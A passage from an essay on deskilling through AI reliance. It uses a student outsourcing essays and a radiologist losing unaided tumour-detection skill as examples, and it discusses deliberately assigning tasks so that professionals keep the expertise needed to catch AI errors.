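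A student who gets his essays from a chatbot is in a worse position than the adult who has forgotten long division. Aylsworth and Castro imagine a student, Ray, who hasn't read the book he is supposed to write about. His friend Rosa dictates an essay, which he copies down word for word and can't explain when his teacher asks. Like Ray, a student who has never written an argued essay may be unable to tell whether a generated one is any good. He also can't make an informed choice to give up the ability, because he doesn't yet know what it would let him do.

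The physical act of writing doesn't matter. Aylsworth and Castro point out that Milton dictated *Paradise Lost*, so a student who can't type may dictate her own argument to an assistant and still be its author. A student who has a chatbot write one essay in a bad week and writes the next four himself misses only a little practice. The loss becomes unacceptable if he never learns to argue, in essays or anywhere else.

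Aylsworth and Castro think students should generally avoid chatbots even for brainstorming and outlining. That advice seems too strict, since Contractor and Reyes's students learned more with AI and most often asked it to explain concepts. A student might write down his own view first, then ask a chatbot for an objection he has missed.

A radiologist who has read breast scans with AI for ten years might no longer be able to find small tumours reliably without it, yet still choose her friends, politics and holidays with as much judgement as ever. If the loss affected only her, she could reasonably accept it.

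Her patients may gain a great deal from the AI. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported that, in a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard screening, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. But the trial did not test what would happen if radiologists lost their skill after years of using the system, or if new radiologists never acquired that skill.

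The hospital employs the radiologist partly to catch what the AI misses. If she can no longer do that, patients may trust her signature, but it doesn't protect them from the AI's mistakes. They haven't agreed to this risk and have no way to discover it, and her satisfaction with the arrangement doesn't justify the harm to a woman whose tumour she missed. Rousse and Scapini expect experts to direct machines whose abilities exceed their own, but argue that people must still supply the judgement and answer for the result. Her loss of skill is therefore unacceptable, even though it leaves her autonomy intact. The colonoscopy study found a fall in detection, which suggests that the danger is real, though it couldn't establish the cause.

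The loss would be worse if her colleagues shared it, because then nobody in the department could correct her. An article in Communications of the ACM warns that AI may erode the capacity of whole organisations as well as the value of individual expertise.

The radiologist doesn't have to keep the skill forever. Doctors once tasted urine to diagnose diabetes, and no patient is worse off because they stopped. If hospitals could show that AI with some other independent check missed fewer cancers than AI with a skilled radiologist, she could stop maintaining the skill. Until then, she and the hospital have a duty to maintain it.

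### Giving people tasks so that they keep their skills

One way to do so is to give people work that AI could do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that systems which divide work between people and AI should occasionally assign a person a task purely to maintain her skill, even if this is slightly less efficient. This addresses a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When machines take over routine work, people handle only the rare, difficult cases, without the regular practice that would have prepared them.

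For junior staff, they propose a system that tracks each person's progress and gives her tasks just beyond what she can do. An AI agent might provide a template at first, then withdraw help as she improves. Without such a system, firms may automate the simple, repetitive tasks through which beginners become experts. Experts could also explain their judgements in detail, or say in advance how a decision might go wrong, so that they don't approve the AI's work without thinking.

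In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. A year later, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported that 16 airline pilots tested in a simulator could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If other professions are similar, people should practise interpreting a situation and deciding what to do, as well as carrying out the task.

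This practice can harm others. If AI finds more tumours than a radiologist whose skill has declined, she may miss a patient's cancer by reading the scan alone. The hospital could instead have her record her own reading before she sees the AI's, or test her on old scans whose outcomes it knows. Tomašev and colleagues offer their proposal tentatively, and it could create other problems. A firm in a hurry may cancel exercises whose benefits take years to appear, and it could use a detailed record of each worker's weaknesses to decide whom to dismiss.

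In private life, people have to set such tasks for themselves. A man might plan one holiday a year without help, or write down what he thinks about a quarrel before asking an assistant about it. The assistant could suggest exercises like these, but he should decide which of his abilities are worth keeping, because that depends on how he wants to live.
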